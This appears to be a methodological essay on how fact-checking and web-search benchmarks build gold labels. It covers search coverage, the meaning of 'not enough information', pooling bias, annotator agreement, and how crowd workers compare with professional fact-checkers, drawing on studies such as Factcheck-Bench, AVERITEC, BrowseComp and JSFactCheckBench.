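False claims are harder to refute when they describe something that doesn't exist, because few people write pages about things that didn't happen. A wrong birth year is easier, since a birth certificate refutes it. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty in Factcheck-Bench, where annotators had to search beyond the supplied snippets for 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) but only 125 of about 472 true ones (26%). The true claims that needed extra searching were mostly about specialist subjects or little-known people, places and companies.

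Questions with a supposedly unique answer have the same problem. It's easy to check that an answer fits all the clues but hard to show that no other answer does. One BrowseComp question asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum. The reference answer is correct, but Chen and colleagues found that the story credits three usernames.

LiveBrowseComp tried to prevent this by running four models eight times each on every question and collecting all the answers they proposed. Reviewers then checked whether any answer other than the reference met every condition, and removed the question if one did. The paper still says it can't guarantee that each answer is unique. All 32 attempts at a question may miss the same valid alternative, especially if the models use the same search engine.

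### Estimating what a search missed

A simple calculation shows how repeated searching helps. Suppose a decisive page exists and each search has a 0.3 chance of finding it. If the searches are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times:

chance of finding the page = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 0.83

Five searches therefore find the page 83% of the time. Reaching 95% would take nine.

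Assuming the searches are independent is generous, because slightly reworded queries often return the same results. If two of the five searches repeat earlier ones, only three count, and the chance of finding the page falls to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the search engine hasn't indexed the page, the chance is zero however many searches the annotator makes.

The result also assumes that every page is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the claims have an easy page, which each search finds with probability 0.5, and half have a hard one, which each search finds with probability 0.1. The average probability is still 0.3, but five searches now find the page for 69% of claims overall. They succeed for 97% of the easy claims and 41% of the hard ones, so the extra searches mostly help with the easy claims.

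We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a failed search should change an annotator's mind. If a decisive page has a 50% chance of existing before the search, one failed search lowers that chance to 41%, and five independent failures lower it to 14%. That may be enough for a "not enough information" label, but it's far from proof that no evidence exists.

In practice nobody knows that the chance is 0.3. Capture–recapture estimates coverage from what searchers find. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked. For web pages, two people search separately and compare their lists.

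Suppose searcher A finds 20 relevant pages, searcher B finds 15, and 10 pages appear on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 pages, or half. If B also found half of all the relevant pages, there must be about 30:

estimated total = (pages A found × pages B found) / pages both found = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pages, so about five are still missing and their combined coverage is about 83%. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and even if all the assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

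The method assumes that the searchers work independently, that every relevant page is equally easy to find, and that both searchers agree on which pages are relevant. A shared search engine breaks the first two assumptions. It puts the same popular pages at the top for both searchers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the engine could return only 30 of 50 relevant pages, the two lists would look exactly as they do above and the estimate would still be 30, although the searchers had found only half of the relevant pages.

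The estimate can also be too high if the searchers divide up the work, for example by having one read newspapers and the other scientific journals, because their lists will hardly overlap. The method is probably most useful as a warning. If two people using the same search engine still find very different pages, a single annotator's search is missing a lot.

### What incomplete searching does to scores

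People who evaluate search engines have studied incomplete evidence for decades, notably in TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. Nobody can read every document in a large collection for every query, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers take the top results from each participating system, merge them into one pool, and have people judge only those documents. They then treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

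*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) examined whether this was fair. Comparisons between systems appeared reliable, but measured recall (the share of relevant documents that a system finds) was too high, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. For example, a system that finds 40 of the 50 known relevant documents appears to have a recall of 80%. If there are another 50 that nobody found, its true recall is 40%.

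Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested the usual measures on judgements with much larger gaps and found that they were not robust. They proposed a measure that ignores unjudged documents and depends only on whether a system ranks known relevant documents above known irrelevant ones. It gave similar results to existing measures when judgements were complete and was more robust when they weren't. Buckley and Voorhees concluded that larger pooled collections should be useful even with incomplete and imperfect judgements.

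Pooling is also biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool, as Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*. A new system may find relevant documents that none of the older ones returned, and those documents count against it because nobody has judged them.

Fact-checking benchmarks have a similar weakness. Their gold labels depend on the pages that annotators found, usually with one search engine at one time. Like a system outside the pool, a model that uses a different search engine can lose points for finding a page that the annotators missed.

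Zobel's finding that comparisons are still reliable is therefore only partly reassuring for fact-checking. One missed document usually changes recall only a little in a search evaluation, but finding one missed page can change a fact-checking label from "not enough information" to "refuted". The models that search best are the most likely to find such pages, so the errors may not affect all models equally. Benchmark builders could reduce the problem by collecting pages from several search tools before anyone assigns a label. When a model cites a page that no annotator saw, someone should read it before marking the model wrong.

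### What people achieve

BrowseComp gives a sense of how often people fail at very hard searches. OpenAI's human trainers tried 1,255 of the questions without help from AI assistants and could give up after two hours. Three later results come from similar tests:

| Questions | Time allowed | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, tested by OpenAI | Two hours | 29% (367 of 1,255) |
| BrowseComp, tested by the LiveBrowseComp team | At least two hours before giving up | 30% |
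| LiveBrowseComp | At least two hours before giving up | 31% |
| EvoBrowseComp | Two hours | 22% |

In OpenAI's test, a question counted as "solved" if the trainer found an answer they were willing to submit. Only 317 of the 367 submitted answers matched the reference, so trainers got the expected answer to about 25% of the questions. The other 50 answers (14%) show that a person can search for a long time, feel satisfied, and still reach a different answer from the question writer's.

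Some of those 50 trainers may have been right. Chen and colleagues found BrowseComp questions that were themselves wrong, including one about an author who later returned to acting. The author and the actor were two people with the same name.

The figures for EvoBrowseComp come from *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to write questions from recent web pages. Six people each tried 100 of them. The low solve rate partly reflects faults in the questions. When people checked 400 questions with the evidence in front of them, only 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording that matched it, and an answer that followed from it. Someone could spend two hours on one of the faulty questions without any chance of finding the intended answer.

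None of these rates applies to ordinary claims. BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp use questions deliberately written to be hard to search for, and LiveBrowseComp dropped any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes. By contrast, Factcheck-Bench's annotators left only 30 of 661 claims undecided. The hard benchmarks are a better guide to cases where the decisive page is obscure. Even two hours of searching usually fails then, and a "not enough information" label reflects the difficulty of the search more than the evidence.

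Models scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower on LiveBrowseComp's recent questions than on BrowseComp, while people solved about the same share of both. The paper concludes that answers to the new questions aren't harder to find by searching, and that models had been answering BrowseComp questions by relying on facts they already knew. The human results support that, although similar solve rates don't prove that the two sets are equally difficult in every respect.

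### What searching costs

Before building Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues tried doing all the annotation by hand, with two people annotating each of ten examples. A response of about 400 words took more than four hours. Finding evidence took the most time, especially on unfamiliar topics. One claim, about the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel, had no obvious source to check. The team concluded that people could not practically go through all the relevant web pages and pick the best evidence in a limited time. Pairs of annotators also struggled to agree on which evidence to use.

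The team then built a tool that split responses into claims and fetched snippets automatically. Annotating a response of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes with the tool, compared with about an hour and a half to annotate a 120-word response by hand. However, about 62% of the snippets were irrelevant.

JSFactCheckBench, another fact-checking benchmark, reports a cost of USD 7.50 per claim, and DeepFact, which tests the checking of long research reports, took 400 hours of experts' time. The last column below divides the reported figures where possible.

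| Benchmark | Reported cost | What it includes | Approximate cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Advice to spend no more than 2–3 minutes per claim | Searching Wikipedia and labelling | 2–3 minutes per claim |
| Factcheck-Bench, by hand | 1.5 hours for a 120-word response with about five bullet points | Splitting into claims, searching, judging and correcting | 18 minutes per bullet point |
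| Factcheck-Bench, with the tool | 15–30 minutes per response | The same work, with suggested claims and snippets | 2–4 minutes per claim |
| BrowseComp-Plus | More than 400 hours for 1,005 questions | Checking supplied pages, marking passages and searching for missing evidence, with the answer known | 24 minutes per question |
| LiveBrowseComp | About USD 9.60 an hour | One person's pay for at least two hours of searching | At least USD 19 per failed attempt |
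| JSFactCheckBench | USD 7.50 per claim | Labelling | USD 7.50 per claim |
| DeepFact | 400 hours | Experts' time | Not reported per claim here |

These figures aren't directly comparable. FEVER's is advice rather than a measurement, and its annotators searched only one website. BrowseComp-Plus annotators knew the answer and started with suggested pages, but they took far longer per item because they had to find support for every clue. Most projects also need at least two people per item, plus time to settle disagreements, so a finished label can easily take twice the annotator time shown in the table.

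Much of the money spent on search-based labeling goes to searches that find nothing. In the EvoBrowseComp test, people gave up on 78% of 600 attempts. At two hours each, those failures took 936 hours, or about seven hours for every question that someone solved. Even with a 30-minute limit, every 100 failed searches take 50 hours.

A fixed time limit for every claim is therefore a poor use of the budget. If an official record settles a claim in two minutes, another twenty minutes of searching will rarely change the label. That time is better spent on claims where the annotator found nothing, and on those labelled "refuted" only because no supporting evidence turned up. A second person should check these claims from scratch, preferably with a different search engine.

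### Whether searching improves judgement

It seems obvious that people judge claims better after looking for evidence, but two large studies point in different directions.

*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reports five experiments with members of the public. In the first, participants judged news articles within about two days of publication, and some were encouraged to search online before deciding. The researchers treated the most common verdict from a panel of professional fact-checkers as correct. Participants who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. This is a relative increase, not a rise of 19 percentage points.

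The search results probably explain this effect. In one experiment, the researchers recorded participants' results through a browser extension and found the effect concentrated among people who saw lower-quality sources. Copying an article's headline into the search box was particularly likely to bring up unreliable sites, since other sites that repeat a false story often repeat its wording. The researchers call the underlying problem a data void, meaning a topic with unreliable pages but few reliable ones. The newness of the articles can't fully explain the effect, because the researchers found a similar one with articles that were months old.

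Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Searching for or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Bias*. They asked liberal and conservative crowd workers to judge 374 articles under three conditions. One group only read the article. Another searched for evidence and submitted a link to the best page they found. A third reviewed links the searchers had collected, without searching themselves.

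Searching brought the workers' judgements closest to those of journalists. Searching and reviewing links each reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. The combined ratings of 16 or more workers who had searched predicted another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did.

The studies differ in ways that could explain these results. Aslett and colleagues measured how individuals' belief in false articles changed, while Resnick and colleagues measured how closely groups' judgements matched those of journalists across a mixture of articles. Searching could improve accuracy on average and still reduce it for the false stories with the worst search results. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources, so on a mixture of true and false articles, searching would make some judgements more accurate and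 others less accurate.

Combining many ratings also removes mistakes that only a few people make, but not those that nearly everyone makes because the same misleading page comes first in the results. Resnick and colleagues' workers had to choose and submit their best evidence, which may have made them more careful than participants who were simply encouraged to search. Neither study varied all these features separately, so we can't say which mattered most.

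Annotation projects usually resemble the crowd-worker study more closely, because they pay people, ask for links and combine several judgements, but they seldom have 16 people per claim. With two or three annotators, one bad page at the top of the search results can decide the label. This is most likely when the claim comes from a new false story. For such claims, annotators should look for the story's original source instead of searching for the headline, and check whether apparently separate reports all copied the same source.

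## Turning what was found into a label

Two annotators looking at the same pages can choose different labels because they follow different rules for turning what they found into a label. These rules matter most when the search has found nothing.

### What finding nothing means

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims in a collection are false. Annotators find a refutation for 60% of the false claims and support for 90% of the true ones, and no page misleads them. They find nothing on 80 of the 200 false claims and 80 of the 800 true ones, so a claim with no evidence is false with probability 80 / (80 + 80) = 0.5.

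If f is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that annotators can refute, and s the share of true claims that they can support, then:

probability that a claim with no evidence is false = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

The answer depends heavily on search coverage, which can differ between true and false claims. With 20% of claims false:

| False claims refuted | True claims supported | Claims with no evidence, per 1,000 | Share of those that are false |
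|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 160 | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 220 | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 20% |
| 60% | 99% | 88 | 91% |
| 60% | 50% | 480 | 17% |

In the third row, the failed search is not evidence either way, because 20% of the claims were false to begin with. Finding nothing is strong evidence against a claim only when a true claim of that kind would almost certainly have left a trace, as in the fourth row.

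The AVERITEC guidelines apply this idea without the arithmetic. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough evidence" if they still doubted whether a claim was true, but allowed "refuted" when the missing evidence made the claim extremely unlikely. For example, annotators could choose "refuted" for "Shakira is Canadian", because so much information about her is available that a Canadian connection would have turned up. FEVER annotators were told to label the same claim "not enough information", so a model that gives the same answer on both benchmarks could be marked correct on one and wrong on the other.

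The AVERITEC guidelines recommend the label "not enough evidence" for a claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because records of an earlier curfew might never have reached the internet. They recommend the same label for a claim that India's government had announced an internet shutdown. The usual channels for such news don't publish in English, so an annotator could easily have missed a real announcement.

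The guidelines also give the example of a false claim that India's central bank had banned one banknote and introduced another. The annotator first established that the bank posts all its official announcements on its website, then looked there. Finding no announcement where it should have been posted is much stronger evidence against the claim than finding none in a general search.

### The undecided claims in JSFactCheckBench

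In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) present JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark, and explain in unusual detail how its labels were produced. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. One of those models also split the answers into claims, and the final dataset contains 1,913 of these claims.

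For each claim, a language model wrote one search query. The team looked at the top 30 results, removed PDFs and any page outside an allowlist of 1,397 domains, and kept up to ten of the rest. Three professional annotators then read the same pages in the same order and could stop once they reached a judgement. On average, each spent about three minutes on a claim.

They labelled 929 claims supported (48.6%), 250 refuted (13.1%) and 559 not enough information (29.2%). Another 175 were opinions or other statements that nobody could verify. Only two claims had no candidate page, so "not enough information" rarely came from an empty search, as Niwa and colleagues conclude. But a page can appear in the results without containing the needed fact. The label means that up to ten web pages from one query didn't settle the claim. Nobody tried a second query, and official reports and statistics often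 come as PDFs.

Only 6–9% of claims in AVERITEC have the equivalent label. AVERITEC's claims came from published fact-checks, which often link to the deciding evidence, while nobody had checked the claims in JSFactCheckBench before.

The undecided claims make it hard to say how accurate the original answers were. Niwa and colleagues report that 21% of the decided claims (those labelled supported or refuted) were refuted. The error rate among checkable claims is 14% if every undecided claim is true, 47% if every one is false, and 30% if half are false, as in the first worked example.

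#### When one annotator finds something

The team often had to reduce the three annotators' labels to one. If some chose "not enough information" and another chose "supported" or "refuted", the team kept the label that came with evidence. A majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted", and two more annotators discussed the few cases these rules couldn't resolve.

This override rule makes sense when annotators tend to miss things, because it stops two people who missed a decisive passage from outvoting the one who found it. If each of the three annotators has a 60% chance of noticing the passage, at least one will notice it 94% of the time, but a majority will do so only 65% of the time.

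The override rule also lets a single misreading decide the label. If no page settles the claim and each of three annotators has a 5% chance of thinking that one does, the rule gives a wrong label about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A majority vote would do so less than 1% of the time. Both calculations assume that the annotators make mistakes independently, but a misleading sentence could fool all three.

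The team had two more annotators relabel 50 claims using the passages behind the original judgements. All three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims, so misreadings are probably uncommon overall. They are likely more common where one annotator overruled two others, but the team didn't examine those cases separately. A builder could keep the benefit of the rule by having a second person read the passage before one annotator's label overrules the others.

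Annotators treated negative claims differently. When a claim said something had not happened and the candidate pages didn't mention it happening, they chose "supported" and left the evidence link blank. For example, one claim said Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. For the opposite claim, that the agency has announced this, the same pages would have led to "not enough information". But evidence that really supports the negative claim also refutes the positive one. These "supported" labels also lack the evidence that justifies the override rule. Checking the agency's own announcements would be a better basis for either label.

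### Rechecking FEVER's undecided claims

A later search can also test whether the label "not enough information" was right. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and searches the web if that fails. Kolli and colleagues took 150 FEVER claims with the gold label "not enough information" for which the program had consistently found evidence. Two graduate students then judged whether the evidence was enough to support the program's verdict.

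At least one of the two raters accepted the evidence for over 70% of the claims. Their agreement was only 0.385 on Fleiss' kappa, and the reported figures imply that both accepted the evidence for about 46%. They could see the program's verdict while judging, which may have made them more likely to accept the evidence.

The team chose claims for which the program had already found something, so the 70% figure can't be extended to all of FEVER's undecided labels. Those labels also concern only what Wikipedia can settle, so a label can be correct even if a news report confirms the claim. But anyone who uses the labels to score a model with web access will sometimes penalise it for a correct answer.

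The program was also biased toward finding answers, because the prompt for its web search stage let the language model choose only "supported" or "refuted". A program that always reaches a verdict will find "evidence" for many claims that nobody can settle, so a person still has to read that evidence.

### When sources conflict

AVERITEC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers disagreement between sources and true but misleading claims, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. It can also apply when the situation has changed recently and the claim doesn't mention the change. But if a claim covers a whole period and was untrue for part of it, the label is "refuted". The guidelines' example is "Poland has had no terror attacks", which was accurate until 2015.

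Between 6% and 8% of AVERITEC's claims have the conflicting label. The agreement scores reported earlier, 0.619 or 0.503 depending on the formula, cover all four labels together. In a sample of 100 claims, we would expect only about seven to have the conflicting label, too few to show whether annotators apply it consistently. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studies how language models use this label, describes an incomplete attempt to re-audit it.

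A simple rule doesn't work, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues' own program shows. The program labeled a claim as conflicting whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support it and another seemed to refute it. Even when people had gathered the evidence, only 10% of the claims it labeled as conflicting had that gold label. The program often mistook background information for a refutation.

Disagreement between sources and misleading omission need separate labels because annotators check them differently. When sources disagree, the annotator should find out whether they use the same date and definition. AVERITEC let annotators enter up to three answers to a question, but its guidelines asked them to first try rewording the question so that it had only one. When a claim may mislead by omission, the annotator has to decide what a reader would wrongly infer from it, and there may be no source that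 discusses this.

Some teams don't give conflicting evidence its own label. *VeriTrail* let annotators record conflicting evidence with no clear resolution, then counted it as "inconclusive". *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of short factual questions, removed items whose sources conflicted. Removing them makes scoring easier, but the benchmark can no longer test what a model does when sources disagree.

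Parts of a claim can also have different answers. Under AVERITEC's rules, a claim is refuted if one part is refuted and the other is undecided, since one false part makes the whole claim false. If one part is supported and the other is undecided, the whole claim is undecided.

### Which sources count

An annotator can find a page that plainly supports a claim and still have reason to distrust the page. AVERITEC's search tool flagged known sources of misinformation and satire but didn't block them, partly because showing that a claim came from a satirical site can help refute it. Annotators drew evidence from 2,989 domains, and 85 answers relied on flagged sources.

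Niwa and colleagues chose an allowlist because a blocklist admits every bad site that nobody has listed yet. They approved four groups of domains before searching:

- Japanese domains for government, universities, companies and other registered organisations
- 73 organisations listed by the national newspaper association
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 domains that appear at least twice as references on certain Japanese Wikipedia pages

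The allowlist excluded blogging sites and two fact-checking sites, whose articles might give away the verdict. Fixing the list in advance means that every annotator works from the same sources, and anyone can see which ones they were. But most sites on the list qualify because of who runs them, which doesn't ensure that a particular page is accurate. A company selling a health product can qualify just as a ministry can, and health was the most common subject among the questions. An allowlist also excludes good evidence on unlisted sites, which makes annotators more likely to label claims "not enough information". Builders could reduce the first problem by not accepting a company's own page as the only evidence for what its product does.

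Models often choose different sources from people. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 15,992 claims in five languages, taken from Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write these notes to correct misleading posts, and X displays a note publicly once contributors with diverse viewpoints have rated it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and notes into separate claims, each labelled true or false according to the note.

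The researchers let three models search the web, then measured how far the domains they used overlapped with those in the notes. In a second test, they also gave the models the notes' own links:

| Model | Links per verdict, own search | Overlap, own search | Macro-F1, own search | Overlap, with the notes' links | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 21.9 | 0.62 | 83.8 | 0.94 | +2.0 |
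| GPT-5-nano | 1.0 | 0.13 | 75.6 | 0.56 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 0.04 | 78.1 | 0.02 | −0.7 (not significant) |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sources models choose are "systematically misaligned" with those people choose, and that bringing the two closer improves fact-checking. The first conclusion holds for these models, although Grok cites so many pages that some overlap is almost inevitable. Many of Gemini's citations were also generic Google search addresses that don't show the underlying source.

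The second conclusion is weaker. The gold labels came from the notes, so a model that uses the notes' sources should match those labels more often, whether or not the notes are right. Gemini also scored higher than GPT-5-nano even though its sources overlapped less with those in the notes, so using different sources doesn't necessarily lead to worse verdicts.

In an in-house check, the labels matched independent judgements for 90.3% of the examples reviewed. Some mismatches arose because the extracted claim differed slightly from the original, for example with "among the highest" in place of "the highest". Others involved disputed questions such as the status of Kashmir, or notes that addressed a claim's context but not the claim itself.

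### How close a number has to be

Roughly a fifth to a third of AVERITEC's claims are numerical, so annotators often had to decide whether a figure was close enough. The guidelines instructed them to write down any rounding, for example that 4.3 million is approximately 4 million, but set no general limit on how much rounding was acceptable. Two annotators could find the same official figure and disagree only about the rounding.

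A sensible default is to judge a number at the precision the claim uses. "4 million" then covers 3.5 to 4.5 million, so 4.3 million supports it. "4.0 million" covers only 3.95 to 4.05 million, so the same evidence refutes it. This rule doesn't work for limits. A figure of 3.9 million refutes "more than 4 million", even though the gap is small.

When evidence comes from a slightly different date than the claim, the annotator has to judge how fast the number could change. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February. If 33% had been vaccinated by 31 January, the annotator can reason that a jump to 50% in one day is unlikely. For a number that changes quickly, such as a share price, a figure from the day before might not be enough to judge the claim.

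Some claims imply a quantity without giving one. JSFactCheckBench treats a claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students as impossible to verify, because the claim doesn't define "large". Annotators could check the claim if it gave a figure of 22.2 billion yen instead.

### Answers that change

A label can be right when an annotator assigns it and wrong a month later. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 39 of their 85 questions (46%) could change. For 21 of those questions, including one about whether a headset has a particular app, the answer could change within days to a year.

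Their solution is to judge each claim as of a reference time, which is the date they collected the evidence unless the claim specifies another time. Stating this time in the prompt to the models under test changed macro-F1 by up to 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for three of the six models. The evidence date suits a test of fact-checkers, but it doesn't suit a test of the models that wrote the answers, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because some of their claims may have been true when they were written.

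AVERITEC uses the date of the claim instead and allows only older pages. This excludes later fact-checks, but also official figures for the relevant period if they were published after the claim. The restriction is also imperfect because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives each question an effective year and treats "to date" as meaning the end of that year. A year is too coarse for an office that changes hands in June, but with this rule everyone at least knows which answer to give.

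Without a reference time, old gold answers can penalise models for being up to date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, cite a 2023 benchmark that gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and used an automated search to find the current answers as of July 2025:

| Benchmark | Release | Time-sensitive gold answers that differed from the search result |
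|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

Across eight models, 8–24% of answers to the time-sensitive questions matched the search result but not the gold answer. Jiang and colleagues treat these as correct answers marked wrong.

Both sets of figures probably overstate the problem. When people reviewed 105 of the search results, only about 90% accurately reflected the evidence the program had retrieved, and each error could make a valid gold answer look outdated. BoolQ's 64% is especially suspicious. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would differ from the gold answers only about half the time, and it's hard to believe that the correct answers to 64% of these questions have reversed since 2019. The automated comparison probably caused some of the mismatches.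 The percentages also leave out questions whose answers don't change, so they don't describe whole benchmarks.

It can be hard to tell whether an answer is out of date, even with both the old and new versions to hand. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), two PhD students labelled 200 model answers about medicine, law, code and policy as timely, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 152 (76%), with a kappa of 0.621, and a further round of review settled the other 48. Much of the difficulty may come from vague answers, which specifying a reference time wouldn't make easier to label.

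### What to record beside each label

A gold label is much easier to check if the builder keeps what the annotator used to reach it. For a supported or refuted claim, the record should include the page's address, a saved copy of the page, the exact passage, the date of the search and the reference time. The annotator should also write a sentence explaining how the passage leads to the label, including any rounding. Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected such explanations and saved their evidence pages in the Internet Archive.

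A "Not enough information" label needs a longer record because there is no passage to reread. The annotator should list every query, the search engine, the pages opened, the time spent, and any official source that should have contained the evidence. Singh and colleagues kept logs of the queries and sources their models used, and similar logs of people's searches would help a second annotator avoid repeating failed searches.

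It also helps to record when annotators are uncertain. In VeriTrail's annotation study, agreement fell to 0.38 (Krippendorff's alpha) on claims where at least one annotator had reported being uncertain. Those claims are good candidates for paying another annotator to review.

Detailed records also make a benchmark more useful for testing models. Because Niwa and colleagues kept both the deciding passage and the other candidate pages, they could test six models with each. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they were given only the claim and the passage, and from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find the relevant text among the candidate pages. The team had also recorded which claims directly answered the question, and every model was 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on those claims than on supporting details.

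Labels for changeable claims should have a review date based on how soon the answer might change. *DeepFact* (2026) argues that even experts' labels are too fragile to treat as fixed when checking long research reports, because experts have to combine many sources and can easily overlook something. When new evidence overturns a label, the builder should publish the correction as a new version and keep the old one. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a model's score rose because the model improved or because the labels changed.

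## Choosing annotators and checking their accuracy

Even with clear rules and good records, labels will be inaccurate if the annotators are poor at finding and judging evidence. Benchmark builders usually hire crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), professional fact-checkers, or experts in the subject of the claims. These groups are hard to compare fairly because most studies treat the fact-checkers' verdicts as correct, so a crowd that correctly disagrees with a fact-checker is marked wrong.

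### Crowd workers compared with fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,128 crowd workers with three freelance fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles from a pool weighted towards civic and health topics, widely shared posts and likely misinformation. The fact-checkers researched every article online. Each worker judged 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence, without searching. Half of the workers also saw which site had published each article.

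Each person gave each article an accuracy score, and the researchers measured how closely the scores correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Any two fact-checkers' scores correlated at 0.62 on average. The average score from a politically balanced group of eight workers who knew each article's publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62.

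Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match fact-checkers. This comparison is generous to the crowd, because the average of three people's ratings is steadier than one person's and therefore easier to correlate with. If any two fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, another one like them would correlate with the average of three at about:

0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3] = 0.72

By that standard, 22 workers came close to one fact-checker but didn't quite match one.

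In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found a clearer gap between fact-checkers and the public. They chose 135 popular articles from sites known for low-quality news and sent each one to professional fact-checkers and about 90 members of the public, who all had to answer within 72 hours of publication. A single fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, or 64% when they included only people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, on a set of articles where the fact-checkers themselves reached 69.4%.

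*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) suggests three reasons why its results differ from those of Allen and colleagues. The articles in its study all came from low-quality sites, they were new, and participants received the full text. In the earlier study, many of the articles were months or years old, and workers saw only the headline and opening sentence. *A Modest Ox* doesn't argue that either design is better. Because all three features differ, comparing the two studies can't show which one matters most.

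Reviews of this research also differ in emphasis. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* reports that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across many study designs. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media*, conclude that community efforts can't replace professionals. These findings can both be right, because a strong correlation across thousands of posts is enough for a social network to show doubtful posts to fewer people, but a gold label has to be right for each claim.

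The low cost of crowds also depends on conditions few benchmarks share. Allen and colleagues spent roughly USD 0.90 per article on ten ratings of about 36 seconds each, but the workers didn't search, so they were judging how plausible a story sounded. That can work for a sensational headline from an unfamiliar site, but workers would need to search to catch a wrong birth year.

Most benchmarks use two or three annotators per claim, so choosing them well matters more than it would with a larger crowd. When Allen and colleagues kept only workers with above-average political knowledge, a crowd of 26 did not improve significantly, because individual errors already tended to cancel out. But about half as many workers were needed to match the fact-checkers' correlation with each other.

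### How often fact-checkers agree with each other

Professional fact-checkers are a less certain standard than these comparisons imply. When Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers rate articles as true, misleading, false or "can't tell", all three chose the same label for only 49.3% of the articles. The researchers discussed a trial batch with the fact-checkers and found reasoned disagreements rather than misunderstandings or sloppy work, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low agreement.

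*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared two established American organisations, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only one in ten statements had a verdict from both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

An earlier draft of Lim's paper gave a kappa of 0.52 and said that 14 of 70 statements had received opposite ratings. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes the draft's abstract. Poynter (2017) found no statement that one organisation had called true and the other false. Lim had split each five-step scale in two, so ratings on neighbouring steps could count as opposites. Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post replied that the study did not account for the fuzzy line between two of his newspaper's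 ratings, and PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, thought it matched the two scales too rigidly.

Some of the disagreement in the middle of the scale follows from how rating scales work. For example, a scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true) might be divided into five ratings of 20 points each, with each fact-checker placing claims on it with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. If a claim belongs at 5, the nearest boundary is 15 points away, and two fact-checkers choose the same rating about 88% of the time. If it belongs at 50, the boundaries on both sides are 10 points away, and they agree only about 52% of the time, even though their errors are no larger. Lim adds that politicians sometimes word statements ambiguously on purpose, which would make the errors larger.

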